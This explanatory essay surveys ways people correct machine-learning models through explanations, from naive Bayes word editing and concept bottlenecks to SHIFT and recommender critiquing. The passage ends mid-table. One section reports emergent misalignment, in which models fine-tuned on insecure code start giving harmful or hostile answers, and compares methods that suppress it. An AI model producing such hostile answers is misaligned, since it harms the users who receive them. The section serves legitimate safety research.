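Those students never saw what their comments did to the classifier. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a prototype email program in which people change the words the classifier relies on and immediately see its predictions change.

They started from two sets of principles, one for explanations and one for corrections. An explanation should be sound (everything in it is true of the model) and complete (it leaves out nothing important), but it should not overwhelm people. People should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself and undo them. The system should never disregard a correction, and it should show even the small effects of each one.

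These aims are hard to combine in a complicated model. Describing a neural network as a short list of decisions is unsound, and explaining a model with 10,000 words by its top ten is incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a model they could explain almost in full. EluciDebug uses naive Bayes and starts with only the ten most informative words. In their tests, using up to 50 words did not improve accuracy.

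For a message *d*, the classifier gives folder *c* a probability proportional to

Pr(*c*) × ∏ₙ Pr(*w*ₙ | *c*)^*f*ₙ.

Pr(*c*) is the folder's share of the training messages, Pr(*w*ₙ | *c*) is the probability of word *n* in that folder, and *f*ₙ is the number of times the word occurs in the message. With two folders, odds are simpler to work with. The classifier starts with the ratio of the folder sizes and multiplies it by one ratio for each word in the message.

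Suppose the housing association used such a classifier and had trained it on equal numbers of complaints and other messages. The tenant with the repaired lift sends the thank-you note. The classifier uses two items in it: the tenant's address, which is four times as likely in a complaint, and "thanks", which is half as likely. The odds of a complaint are

1 × 4/1 × 1/2 = 2,

or 2:1. That is a probability of 67%, so the note lands among the complaints. The clerk now resets the ratio for the address to 1:1. The odds become

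1 × 1/1 × 1/2 = 1/2,

a probability of 33%, and the note goes to the right folder.

This correction needs no new examples and no penalty term, and it applies to all mail at once. Each word's ratio depends mainly on that word's own counts, so resetting the address doesn't make the classifier rely more on the tenant's signature, but it doesn't reduce the signature's effect either. If the note also contains a signature with a ratio of 4:1, the odds are back at 2:1 until the clerk resets that ratio too.

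EluciDebug makes such edits by changing the counts behind the ratios. It estimates the probability of a word as

Pr(*w*ₙ | *c*) = (*p*ₙ꜀ + *F*ₙ꜀) / (Σₓ *p*ₓ꜀ + Σₓ *F*ₓ꜀),

where *F*ₙ꜀ is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages and *p*ₙ꜀ is a number of imaginary extra occurrences. Naive Bayes classifiers normally set *p*ₙ꜀ to 1, so that a word missing from a folder doesn't get a probability of zero. In EluciDebug each word has a bar for each folder, and a person who drags the bar upwards raises *p*ₙ꜀.

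If the imaginary counts stayed fixed, this feedback would have less influence as the training set grew. If a person adds 10 imaginary occurrences of a word to 10 real ones, the feedback makes up half the total, but once the real count reaches 90, it makes up only a tenth. EluciDebug therefore raises the imaginary counts along with the real ones to keep their ratio constant.

### What 77 people did with it

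Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people with little or no programming experience. Participants had 30 minutes to make a classifier as accurate as possible at telling posts about hockey from posts about baseball. The classifier started with ten labelled posts, and participants had 1,185 unlabelled posts to work with. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 used a version that only let them label posts, without seeing explanations or editing words. Any difference between the groups may therefore come from the explanations, the word editing, or both.

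On average, the people with the full program added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted weights 18.3 times. They removed most of the ten words the program had chosen. They labelled 47 posts, compared with 182 in the other group.

The editing group's classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.85 out of 1, against 0.77 for the people who only labelled posts. Kulesza and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on all the words in the labelled posts instead of a short list, and the labelling group scored higher, with 0.94 against 0.87 for the editing group.

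So half an hour of plain labelling produced the best classifiers in the study when the model could use every word. But each action in the editing group improved the F1 score about twice as much as one in the labelling group when the labelling group's model used the short list, and about one and a half times as much when it used every word. That matters when labels are scarce. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants email about an office sports pool in its own folder, but whose hockey season may end before enough messages arrive to train a classifier. There is less reason to edit words when messages are plentiful and quick to label. The editing tools may also have distracted people from labelling, as three participants who had them labelled nothing.

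Participants also took a test of how well they understood the classifier, on which the editing group averaged 15.8 out of 24 and the labelling group 10.4. Most of the gap came from questions about words with no obvious link to a topic, on which the editing group averaged 6.8 out of 8 and the labelling group 2.8. However, only the editing group received a list of important words with the test, like the one in the program, so some of the difference may come from having the list rather than from understanding the classifier better. Neither group understood that folder size also affects predictions, although the full program explained this with a bar chart. The editing group averaged 1.8 out of 8 on those questions and the labelling group 0.6.

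### Switching off parts of a neural network

A person can directly set the probability that naive Bayes stores for each word, but neural networks have no such number. *LIMEADE* (2020) draws this distinction between transparent models, which people can adjust directly with advice about particular features, and opaque ones, whose explanations often come from a simpler model that approximates them. Editing the simpler model would not change the network. In the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, all four studies in which feedback adjusted a model's parameters directly used naive Bayes.

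Another way is to edit the training data. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe an early experiment by the inventors of LIME, who showed crowd workers the explanations for ten predictions about newsgroup posts. The workers marked words that should not count, and the researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier. The classifier generalised better after each of three rounds. Teso and Kersting's counterexamples also change the training data, but they vary the marked words instead of deleting them.

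Corrections like these begin with individual predictions, so people may never see a fault that the chosen examples don't reveal. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, instead let people inspect and switch off parts of the network itself. They used convolutional networks with 30 filters. Each filter scans a text two, three or four words at a time and passes on its strongest response. The 30 responses form a list of numbers *f*, the features that the network has learned to extract. A final layer with weights *W* and constants *b* turns them into class probabilities:

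*p* = softmax(*Wf* + *b*),

where softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

For each feature, the program collects the phrases in the training texts that triggered it and draws them as a word cloud, with stronger triggers in larger type. A cloud might contain "love my" and "loves his". Ten crowd workers say which class the cloud suggests, or that it could be either. If the majority choice differs from the class that the network's weights favour, the program disables the feature by changing the final layer to

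*p* = softmax((*W* ⊙ *Q*)*f* + *b*).

*Q* is a grid of ones with a column of zeros for each disabled feature, and ⊙ multiplies the two grids entry by entry. The program then retrains the final layer on the original data without changing the filters.

This can only work if the clouds give people an accurate idea of the features. To check, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on just 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be poor, and ranked the features by the workers' answers. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered the F1 score from 0.732 to 0.676, so the workers could recognise useful features. Disabling the ten worst-rated features raised the score only to 0.743, a gain much smaller than the variation between training runs. The method failed on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. In those networks, disabling the middle ten features did more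 harm than disabling the top ten, probably because the clouds did not represent the features well.

The main experiments used training data with known faults. One classifier learned to separate newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism and was tested on web pages about the same subjects. Another learned to tell positive from negative clothing reviews and was tested on music reviews. Two more learned from data with a gender bias, one from short biographies of surgeons and nurses and the other from tweets labelled as abusive or not. For these two, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues calculated the absolute difference between the overall error rate and the error rate for texts mentioning men, did the same for texts mentioning women, and added the two differences. A smaller sum means less bias.

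| Test | Original network | After the crowd's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Religion, newsgroup posts (F1) | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Religion, web pages (F1) | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews (F1) | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Music reviews (F1) | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Surgeon or nurse (gap in false positives) | 0.250 | 0.163 |
| Surgeon or nurse (gap in false negatives) | 0.338 | 0.149 |
| Abusive or not (gap in false positives) | 0.232 | 0.303 |
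| Abusive or not (gap in false negatives) | 0.212 | 0.220 |

Many of the religion classifier's features for atheism relied on a shortcut, the names of people who posted in the newsgroup, such as Keith and Schneider. After people disabled these features, the classifier did slightly worse on the newsgroup, where the names are useful, but clearly better on web pages, where they are not. The clothing classifier had fewer problems and improved little. One of its disabled features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in happy reviews of children's clothes but don't indicate whether a reviewer liked an album.

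Gender bias was harder to remove. The crowd's choices reduced it in classifying surgeons and nurses but increased it in detecting abusive language. Many features responded to phrases that combined gendered words with relevant evidence, such as "his surgical expertise" or "these girls are terrible". Workers saw relevant words in the word clouds for these features and kept them. After the other features were removed, the retrained layer may have relied on these mixed features even more, which would explain the increase.

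Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then had one annotator disable every feature whose main phrases contained a gendered word. On the abuse data, this reduced the two gaps to 0.205 and 0.184, but it disabled 18 of the 30 features and lowered the F1 score from 0.783 to 0.743. On the biographies, the same rule disabled only 12 features, reduced the gaps to 0.118 and 0.085, and lowered F1 by less than two points. A person can only keep or discard a whole feature, so the loss in F1 depends on how thoroughly the network has mixed gendered words with useful evidence in the same features.

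These experiments compared the edited networks with the originals, but not with networks that had the same number of features removed at random. The workers' judgement probably mattered, because the improvement on web pages is large and the disabled names are plausible choices. The small gain on music reviews is weaker evidence.

People can inspect thirty word clouds quickly, but the basic version of BERT has 768 features before its final layer. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest disabling larger components of such models instead, but a larger component is more likely to respond to several patterns, some useful and some harmful. The clouds may also expose private text from the training data to the people who inspect them.

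### Correcting the influence of training examples

Highlighted words suit tasks in which single words carry the evidence, but are less suitable for natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives the example of a model judging whether "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" implies "The secretary encouraged the manager". It does, and the model answers correctly. The reason for its answer is easier to see from the training examples that most supported it than from highlighted words. In one example, both sentences are "Because you're having fun". Another pairs "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price". This suggests that the model predicts implication when two sentences share most of their words. If so, it would make mistakes on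 pairs that use the same words to describe different events.

*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) lets people correct this kind of explanation. The system uses influence functions to find the training examples that most supported a prediction. As Teso and colleagues describe it, a person then judges whether each example deserves its influence. The system adds copies of the examples the person considers relevant to the training data, with some words replaced by synonyms, so that these examples outweigh the others, which stay in the data. Zylberajch and colleagues report that this reduces the model's reliance on misleading patterns.

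In the Enron study, students had the most trouble understanding explanations that showed a similar email. This is a reason for caution, because those explanations were of nearly the same kind as HILDIF's: each showed the training example whose removal would most have changed the score. But the students had to guess how the program used the similar email, whereas a HILDIF user only has to judge whether an example is relevant.

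People can also find wrong labels by looking at influential training examples. Teso and colleagues describe a method called CINCER, which checks whether the model rates a new message's label as unlikely. If so, it finds the training examples responsible for that rating, and a person can relabel the new message, the older examples, or both. *InfFeed* (2024) uses influence functions to select labels for people to check in datasets that were first labelled automatically. In both cases people correct labels, and the explanation determines which ones they look at. In the housing office, the clerk might use such a method to find an old thank-you note that somebody had filed as a complaint.

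### Reasons written as sentences

Some of the Enron students' suggestions were already complete rules. One student wanted a message to go to Enron News if it contained "changes" and "policy". A program can turn such a sentence into a labelling rule, which assigns the label if the condition holds and otherwise assigns none. It can then run the rule over unsorted mail and train a classifier on the results. The classifier may learn from other words in those messages and so sort mail the rule doesn't cover. Stumpf and colleagues' more successful method was a crude version of this that used lists of words instead of sentences.

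A written rule can express more than a changed weight can. "Changes" and "policy" may each be weak evidence and together be strong evidence. Naive Bayes multiplies a separate ratio for each word, so it can't represent this without a new feature for the pair. But the program has to interpret the written rule correctly, and a bad rule mislabels every message it matches. The student who mentioned the chairman gave a clear reason, but a program would have needed a list of Enron's staff to apply it.

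A large language model can use many such sentences directly. It can sort messages by criteria in its prompt, the text it receives with each message, and it often has the background knowledge that the older classifiers lacked. The clerk could correct it by adding to the criteria that the sender's identity is not evidence of a complaint. The correction needs no retraining, and the clerk can undo it by deleting the sentence.

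Changing the prompt, however, is less reliable than changing a weight. When the clerk resets a ratio to 1:1 in naive Bayes, the address can no longer affect the result. Adding a sentence to the prompt leaves the language model's parameters unchanged, and the address is still part of the input. The address may have no effect on the output for most messages but still change it for others, especially where the rest of the message is ambiguous. To rule out any effect, the association would have to delete the address before the model receives the message.

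The clerk might instead edit the reason the model writes after its answer. The edit affects later messages only if somebody adds it to the criteria or trains the model on it. It may also miss the real fault, since the written reason may not reflect how the model chose its answer. A more reliable check is to swap the addresses in the same messages, run the model again, and count how many messages it puts in a different folder.

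## What can people correct when an explanation names concepts instead of words?

The clerk can object to a tenant's address by marking it, because it is one item in the message. Suppose the sorter is more likely to label a message a complaint when a woman wrote it. The clerk could mark "Mrs", but the sorter could still infer the writer's gender from a first name or "my husband". *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes the same point about Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with 28 professions. The classifier isn't given a person's gender but can infer it from names, pronouns and other expressions.

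Marking more words doesn't solve this, because many phrases, like "his surgical expertise" in the FIND experiments, mix the unwanted property with useful evidence. A system can act on "do not use gender" only if it has a part representing gender that people can change separately. Developers can build such parts into a model, or people can look for them in an existing one.

### Concept bottleneck models

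Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, took the first route. They split a model into two functions. The first, *g*, takes the input *x* and predicts a value for each of several concepts that people have chosen in advance. The second, *f*, receives only those values and predicts the answer:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

The named concepts form a bottleneck because everything the model uses has to pass through them. The drawback is that the training data must contain the true value of every concept as well as the label.

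One bottleneck model graded arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a four-level scale, using ten properties that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird in 11,788 photographs from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as a standard network, with a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade compared with 0.44. They were less accurate on the birds, misidentifying 20% to 24% of the photographs compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

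If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, they can change that value, and *f* recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections with a program that replaced predicted values with the true ones from the dataset. Replacing two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. These results are optimistic because the program never misjudged a concept.

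Corrections helped most when *f* had learned from true concept values, which are what a person supplies, rather than from *g*'s predictions. Koh and colleagues also trained some models with *f* and *g* together, using a constant λ to set how much the concepts counted relative to the answer. In an x-ray model with λ = 0.01, the concept values no longer matched their names well, and correcting them slightly increased the error. A related fault is leakage, in which a concept's value carries extra information about the answer. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a penalty against leakage, and in its simulations accuracy rose steadily with each group of concepts corrected.

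Naming concepts can also weaken a shortcut that nobody has corrected. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 63% of the test pictures wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds and no single background predicts it well. A concept tied to one background would not help in this way.

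### One case or every case

Changing a concept's value affects one prediction. Suppose the housing association's sorter had a bottleneck with three concepts, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and turned the following score into a probability that the message is a complaint:

4 × (reports a defect) + 3 × (frequent complainer) − 2 × (expresses thanks) − 2.

The tenant with the repaired lift sends the thank-you note, and the sorter wrongly marks it as reporting a defect. The score is 4 + 3 − 2 − 2 = 3, a probability of 95%. The clerk changes "reports a defect" to 0, which lowers the score to −1 and the probability to 27%. The note is now in the right folder, but *g* is unchanged and may make the same mistake with the next thank-you note. To prevent that, somebody has to add the corrected value to the training data and retrain *g*.

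A week later the tenant asks for a parking permit. The sorter gets all three concepts right, but the score is 3 − 2 = 1, a probability of 73%, so it files the request with the complaints. The clerk has no wrong value to correct, because the fault is in *f*, which counts a true fact that should not matter. Changing the weight of "frequent complainer" from 3 to 0 gives a score of −2 and a probability of 12%, and the change applies to all later mail from everyone. Koh and colleagues tested only corrections to single cases.

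Studies with real users suggest caution about automatically using such corrections as training data. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the experts' changes corrected errors. Lay people working with an accurate model mostly switched concepts on or off, apparently to learn how the model worked. A system that retrained on every change would therefore learn from values that people had deliberately set wrong.

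People may also leave real errors alone. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found that the odds of somebody changing a concept were about five times as high when the model had the concepts wrong as when it had them right. But the fitted odds imply that a typical participant still changed nothing in most trials with wrong concepts.

### Finding concepts in a trained model

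A concept bottleneck contains only the concepts that people thought of in advance, so it is unlikely to include an unexpected shortcut. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a method that instead looks for concepts that a language model has already learned.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single position in such a list, a neuron, rarely has a meaning that people can recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list *x* as a sum of more meaningful parts:

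*x* = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + *b* + *ε*.

Each *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and *f*ᵢ measures how strongly it is present in the text. The constant *b* is the same for all texts, and *ε* is the part the sum does not reproduce. Training makes *ε* small but also penalises large values of *f*ᵢ, so that only a few features are active at a time. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there were numbers in *x*. One feature responded to words associated with women in biographies of women, and another to "nurse" and "RN". *ε* accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a person inspecting the features can't see what it contains.

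SHIFT starts with a classifier built on such a model and has four steps.

1. The program estimates how much the classifier's loss on the training data would change if it set each feature to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, so it approximates the effects with gradients. It keeps the features with the largest effects.
2. A person inspects each remaining feature by reading the texts that activate it most and the words whose probabilities change most without it. The person then decides whether the feature is relevant to the task.
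3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero for every input.
4. Optionally, it retrains the classifier on the same data to recover any accuracy lost in the third step.

The person never has to label an example, and in principle doesn't need to know what the shortcut is before starting.

### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, using a classifier that took its input from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in their training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the labels using either gender or profession. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

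The first step left 67 features. Marks and colleagues inspected these themselves and judged 55 irrelevant, many of which detected gendered names or pronouns. The table shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's profession and how often it matched their gender, where 50% is chance. The last column gives the lowest accuracy on profession among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
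|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with test labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing compares each biography's activations with those for 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and classifies the biography from these similarities alone. SHIFT did better, and with retraining it almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing features to remove by human judgement also worked at least as well as having a program choose 55 features using the gender labels.

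Marks and colleagues had planned to apply the same procedure to neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. When other machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the most influential units from 0 to 100, the features averaged 81.5 and the neurons 36.0. Less specialised users might find both harder to understand.

### Deleting the pronouns instead

The post *SHIFT relies on token level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* describes a much simpler method that does as well as SHIFT with retraining. The method deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trains a classifier on activations from an early layer of the same language model. This classifier identified 93.7% of professions correctly overall and 89.2% in the worst group. Accuracy was 86.5% with activations from the layer that SHIFT's classifier used.

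The post also tests SHIFT without the features from the embedding, the model's first stage, where each word still has its own representation. Accuracy on profession fell only to 84%, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's benefit therefore came from features tied to single words. In these biographies, a short list of words carried most of the gender information the classifier used, although in principle gender may be spread over many expressions.

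The post seems right to conclude that the dataset is too simple, not that SHIFT is a bad method. The experiment shows that removing the features changes what the classifier depends on, which was not obvious beforehand, but it doesn't show that SHIFT can handle a concept that word deletion can't. Deleting words requires somebody to know that gender is the problem, whereas inspecting features might reveal it. But Marks and colleagues planted the gender shortcut themselves, so their experiment was a weak test of whether inspection can reveal an unknown problem.

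Later work has mostly automated SHIFT. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with a language model and repeated the test on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. Removing features improved biased classifiers built on both. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement:

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with unbiased training − original accuracy).

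SHIFT's original result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on a person to judge the features, but uses a sparse linear classifier to find which ones to inspect. This leaves fewer features to inspect than SHIFT does and takes much less computing time.

A version of Karvonen and colleagues' score became part of *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for comparing autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) advises against using the score to compare them. On artificial data with known features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. When the test removed 50 or more features, better autoencoders tended to score worse. The score is therefore weak evidence that newer autoencoders have made it easier to repair classifiers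 with SHIFT, though a low score doesn't mean that SHIFT would fail on a particular classifier.

### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT removes features after the classifier has learned to use them. Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes them while the model learns. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. If a direction *v* of length 1 represents the unwanted concept, CAFT replaces each activation *h* with

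*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

throughout fine-tuning. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 1), the result is (3, 0). The concept can't help the model fit the training examples, so training has little reason to make the model rely on it.

Somebody still has to choose the directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that CAFT finds candidates by comparing the original model with one that fine-tuning has already made faulty. Developers therefore have to train the faulty model first, interpret the directions that distinguish it, and then train again.

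The best-known test uses a side effect of fine-tuning. Models trained to write insecure code also start giving harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, for instance about ethics. The aim was to teach a model with 32 billion parameters to write insecure code without this side effect. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) report in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* that ordinary fine-tuning produced such answers 4.0% of the time, leaving out incoherent ones. CAFT reduced this to 2.4% with directions from a sparse autoencoder, and to 0.5% with directions from principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main patterns of variation in data. The share of insecure code, which measures the skill, fell from 93.9% to 87.3% with the autoencoder and 84.8% with principal component analysis. The autoencoder version, which most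 resembles SHIFT, thus removed less than half of the side effect.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that CAFT removes too much, because the original model may have good uses for the concept. Their method blocks only the parameter changes that would make the model rely more on the concept, without editing the activations. It eliminated the harmful answers and kept the share of insecure code at 92.3%. It also picks the direction automatically from the changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes, so the best result in this comparison involved no human judgement about concepts. They did, however, choose datasets that plausibly met the method's assumptions, including that the unwanted influence is a single consistent pattern while the task is varied.

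Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, compared CAFT with other methods in nine settings. In one, the training examples taught a model to answer in French but also to give dangerous advice about extreme sports, and only the French was wanted. On average, CAFT was worse than the best methods at suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one, though the averages are very uncertain and the ranking varied between settings. Their own method does almost the opposite of CAFT. It attaches a component that already produces the unwanted trait, so that the rest of the model has less need to learn it, and discards the component after training.

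### When the concept and its label come apart

All these methods need the model to represent the concept separately from what the task requires. Otherwise, correcting the model can make it less accurate. Ravuru and Srivastava applied LEACE, a method that erases a whole concept from a model's activations, to a classifier of film reviews. The cues they had flagged were closely tied to sentiment, which the classifier was supposed to detect, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. This result comes from a single training run, and seven gentler methods changed accuracy by no more than half a percentage point.

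Separation can also vary by topic within the same model. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), removing autoencoder features from the language model Gemma-2-9B reduced its racial and gender stereotypes about professions without harming its ability to recognise which group a name suggests. Removing features selected in the same way for stereotypes about education increased the overall bias.

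A model may also represent a concept in more directions than the one a person removes. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues blocked changes along a direction they had found from labelled answers. The share of harmful answers still rose from 0.6% after one training pass through the insecure code to 3.3% after two. They attribute this rise to the model representing the same trait in new directions.

The label on a direction can be wrong even when tests seem to confirm it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) examines directions that detect concepts, such as "car", in an image model. Some detectors were trained without any examples of their target concept, yet they recognised it only marginally less well than ordinary detectors did. They must have relied on things that tend to accompany the concept. A person who switches off "car" might therefore also switch off roads, and high accuracy in detecting cars would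 not reveal this.

A person correcting a model through concepts has to recognise each concept from the examples on the screen. Karvonen and colleagues compared a language model's judgements of features with human ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.44 on whether a feature related to gender and 0.58 on whether it related to profession, even after adjustments to the instructions. The language model tended to miss real connections. Chanin also cites a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Two people using such autoencoders to correct the same classifier would therefore be judging mostly different features.

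## How do people correct recommender systems through their explanations?

Unlike the clerk's corrections, a correction to a recommender usually affects only the person who makes it, and the recommender need not have made a mistake. A viewer may want fewer violent films even if the recommender correctly predicted that they would watch one. Only the viewer can judge such a correction, so it is easy to give but hard for anyone else to check.

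### What a dislike leaves out

In *ELIXIR*, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021) imagine a viewer, Alice, whose recommender suggests *Fight Club* because she liked *Seven Years in Tibet*, which also stars Brad Pitt; *The Prestige*, which also has a surprise ending; and *Pulp Fiction*, which is also violent. Alice loves Brad Pitt and surprise endings but hates violence, and she liked *Pulp Fiction* for its cast and dark comedy. If she presses a dislike button, the recommender may show her fewer Brad Pitt films. If it tells her that it suggested *Fight Club* because she liked *Pulp Fiction*, she can reject that specific reason instead.

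Some arithmetic makes the problem clearer. Suppose a recommender scores films on two attributes, violence and how well the director suits the viewer, and gives each a weight of 0.5. Film A has the values 0.8 and 0.2, and film B has 0.1 and 0.7:

A: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50,

B: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.40.

The recommender ranks film A above film B. If the viewer rejects violence as a reason and its weight drops to zero, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.35, so the order reverses. If the viewer rejects the director instead, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.05, so A's lead grows. A dislike of film A could come from either objection, so it doesn't determine which weight should change.

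A weight of zero only stops violence from affecting a film's score. A viewer who wants to avoid violence needs a negative weight. At −0.5, film A scores −0.30 and film B scores 0.30. "Violence isn't why I watch films" and "less violent, please" are therefore different corrections, and an interface with a single button for both will apply the wrong one for some people.

### Critiques and user vectors

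Researchers call a request such as "less violent" a critique. *Critiquing-based Modeling of Subjective Preferences* (2021) traces critiques to FindMe, a system that let people browse examples and critique them. Interactive systems have usually treated a critique as a constraint. If someone says a plane ticket is too expensive, the system stops offering tickets at higher prices. This works when somebody has recorded the attribute for every item. *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022) describes the need for a fixed list of attributes as a major limitation. Such a list would include price, but probably not "a plot that keeps you guessing".

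Many newer recommenders represent each person and each film as a vector, a list of numbers learned from past choices, rather than as a list of attributes. They score a film by how well its vector matches the person's. No single number stands for violence, so a person can't set its weight to zero. *Controllable Recommenders using Deep Generative Models and Disentanglement* (2021) describes a way around this that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019, called deep language-based critiquing. The system represents short phrases in the same space as the users and shows some of these phrases as an explanation. When a person rejects a phrase, the system sets it to zero, which changes the person's recommendations.

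A simplified version with two dimensions shows how this can work. Suppose the user vector *u* is (1, 0.5) and the phrase "violent" has the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The recommender scores a film by multiplying its numbers by the user's and adding the products. A film at (0.5, 0.9) scores 0.95, and a film at (0.8, 0) scores 0.80. Rejecting "violent" removes the part of *u* that lies along *v*:

*u* − (*u* · *v*)*v* = (1, 0.5) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3).

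The films now score −0.07 and 0.32, so their order reverses. CAFT does the same calculation on a model's activations, but here the change affects only one person. Both methods can fail when directions overlap. If the viewer's favourite director makes mostly violent films, the directions for the director and for violence will overlap, and rejecting violence will also lower the scores of the director's gentler films.

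The published methods use more elaborate updates. Luo and colleagues followed Wu's work in 2020 with one method that handles several critiques in a row and another that trains more stably and needs less computation. *Interacting with Explanations through Critiquing* (2020) applied the idea to written explanations, letting people remove or add aspects. *Positive and Negative Critiquing for VAE-based Recommenders* (2022) let people ask for more of something as well as less. *Controllable Recommenders* uses no phrases and instead trains parts of the user vector to match known attributes. This gives people control without needing any text, but the system can no longer explain its recommendations.

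### Correcting the link between two films

ELIXIR shows a recommended item next to an item from the person's history that helped produce the recommendation, and the person says whether they like or dislike the similarity between the two. This feedback doesn't require named attributes. Alice can reject what *Fight Club* and *Pulp Fiction* have in common without identifying it as violence or taking back her approval of *Pulp Fiction*.

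The underlying recommender uses a network that links people to the items they liked and similar items to each other. A simulated walker starts at Alice, follows links at random, and jumps back to her with probability 0.15 at each step. The films it visits most often become her recommendations. To explain a recommendation, the program measures how often a walk from each film she liked would reach the recommended film, and shows the liked films with the highest values. These explanations are therefore close to the recommender's actual calculation.

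The program turns Alice's answers into new recommendations in three steps.

1. It spreads each answer to similar pairs, because she can rate only a tiny share of all possible pairs. It creates an imaginary item halfway between the two films, finds the ten items nearest to it, and passes the answer on to the 45 pairs among them.
2. It looks for a vector *w* that, when added to every item's vector, brings liked pairs closer together and moves disliked pairs apart.
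3. It recalculates the similarities between items and runs the walk again.

In the second step, the program minimises

(1/*m*) Σ *F*ᵢⱼ [cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ) − cos(*v*ᵢ + *w*, *v*ⱼ + *w*)] + γ‖*w*‖².

*F*ᵢⱼ is positive if Alice likes the similarity between items *i* and *j* and negative if she dislikes it. The number of pairs with feedback is *m*. The cosine measures similarity and equals 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. For a disliked pair, the expression gets smaller when the new similarity is lower than the old one. The last term keeps *w* small so that feedback on a few pairs doesn't change too much.

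The real film vectors each have 20 unlabeled numbers, but suppose they had only two, for violence and surprise, with *Fight Club* at (0.8, 0.6), *Pulp Fiction* at (0.8, 0) and *The Prestige* at (0.4, 0.9). Adding *w* = (−0.4, 0) to all three reduces the similarity between *Fight Club* and *Pulp Fiction* from 0.80 to 0.55, but reduces the similarity between *Fight Club* and *The Prestige* only from 0.87 to 0.83.

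Ghazimatin and Saha Roy tested ELIXIR with 25 computer science students. Each student named 50 films they liked, then rated 30 recommended films. For each recommendation, they also rated its similarity to ten films from their own list: the five used to explain it and the five least similar to it. Finally, they rated new recommendations made with different parts of this feedback. The students did the same for books, spending about 14 hours each on films and 14 on books. The table shows the share of new film recommendations that the students liked.

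| Feedback used | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
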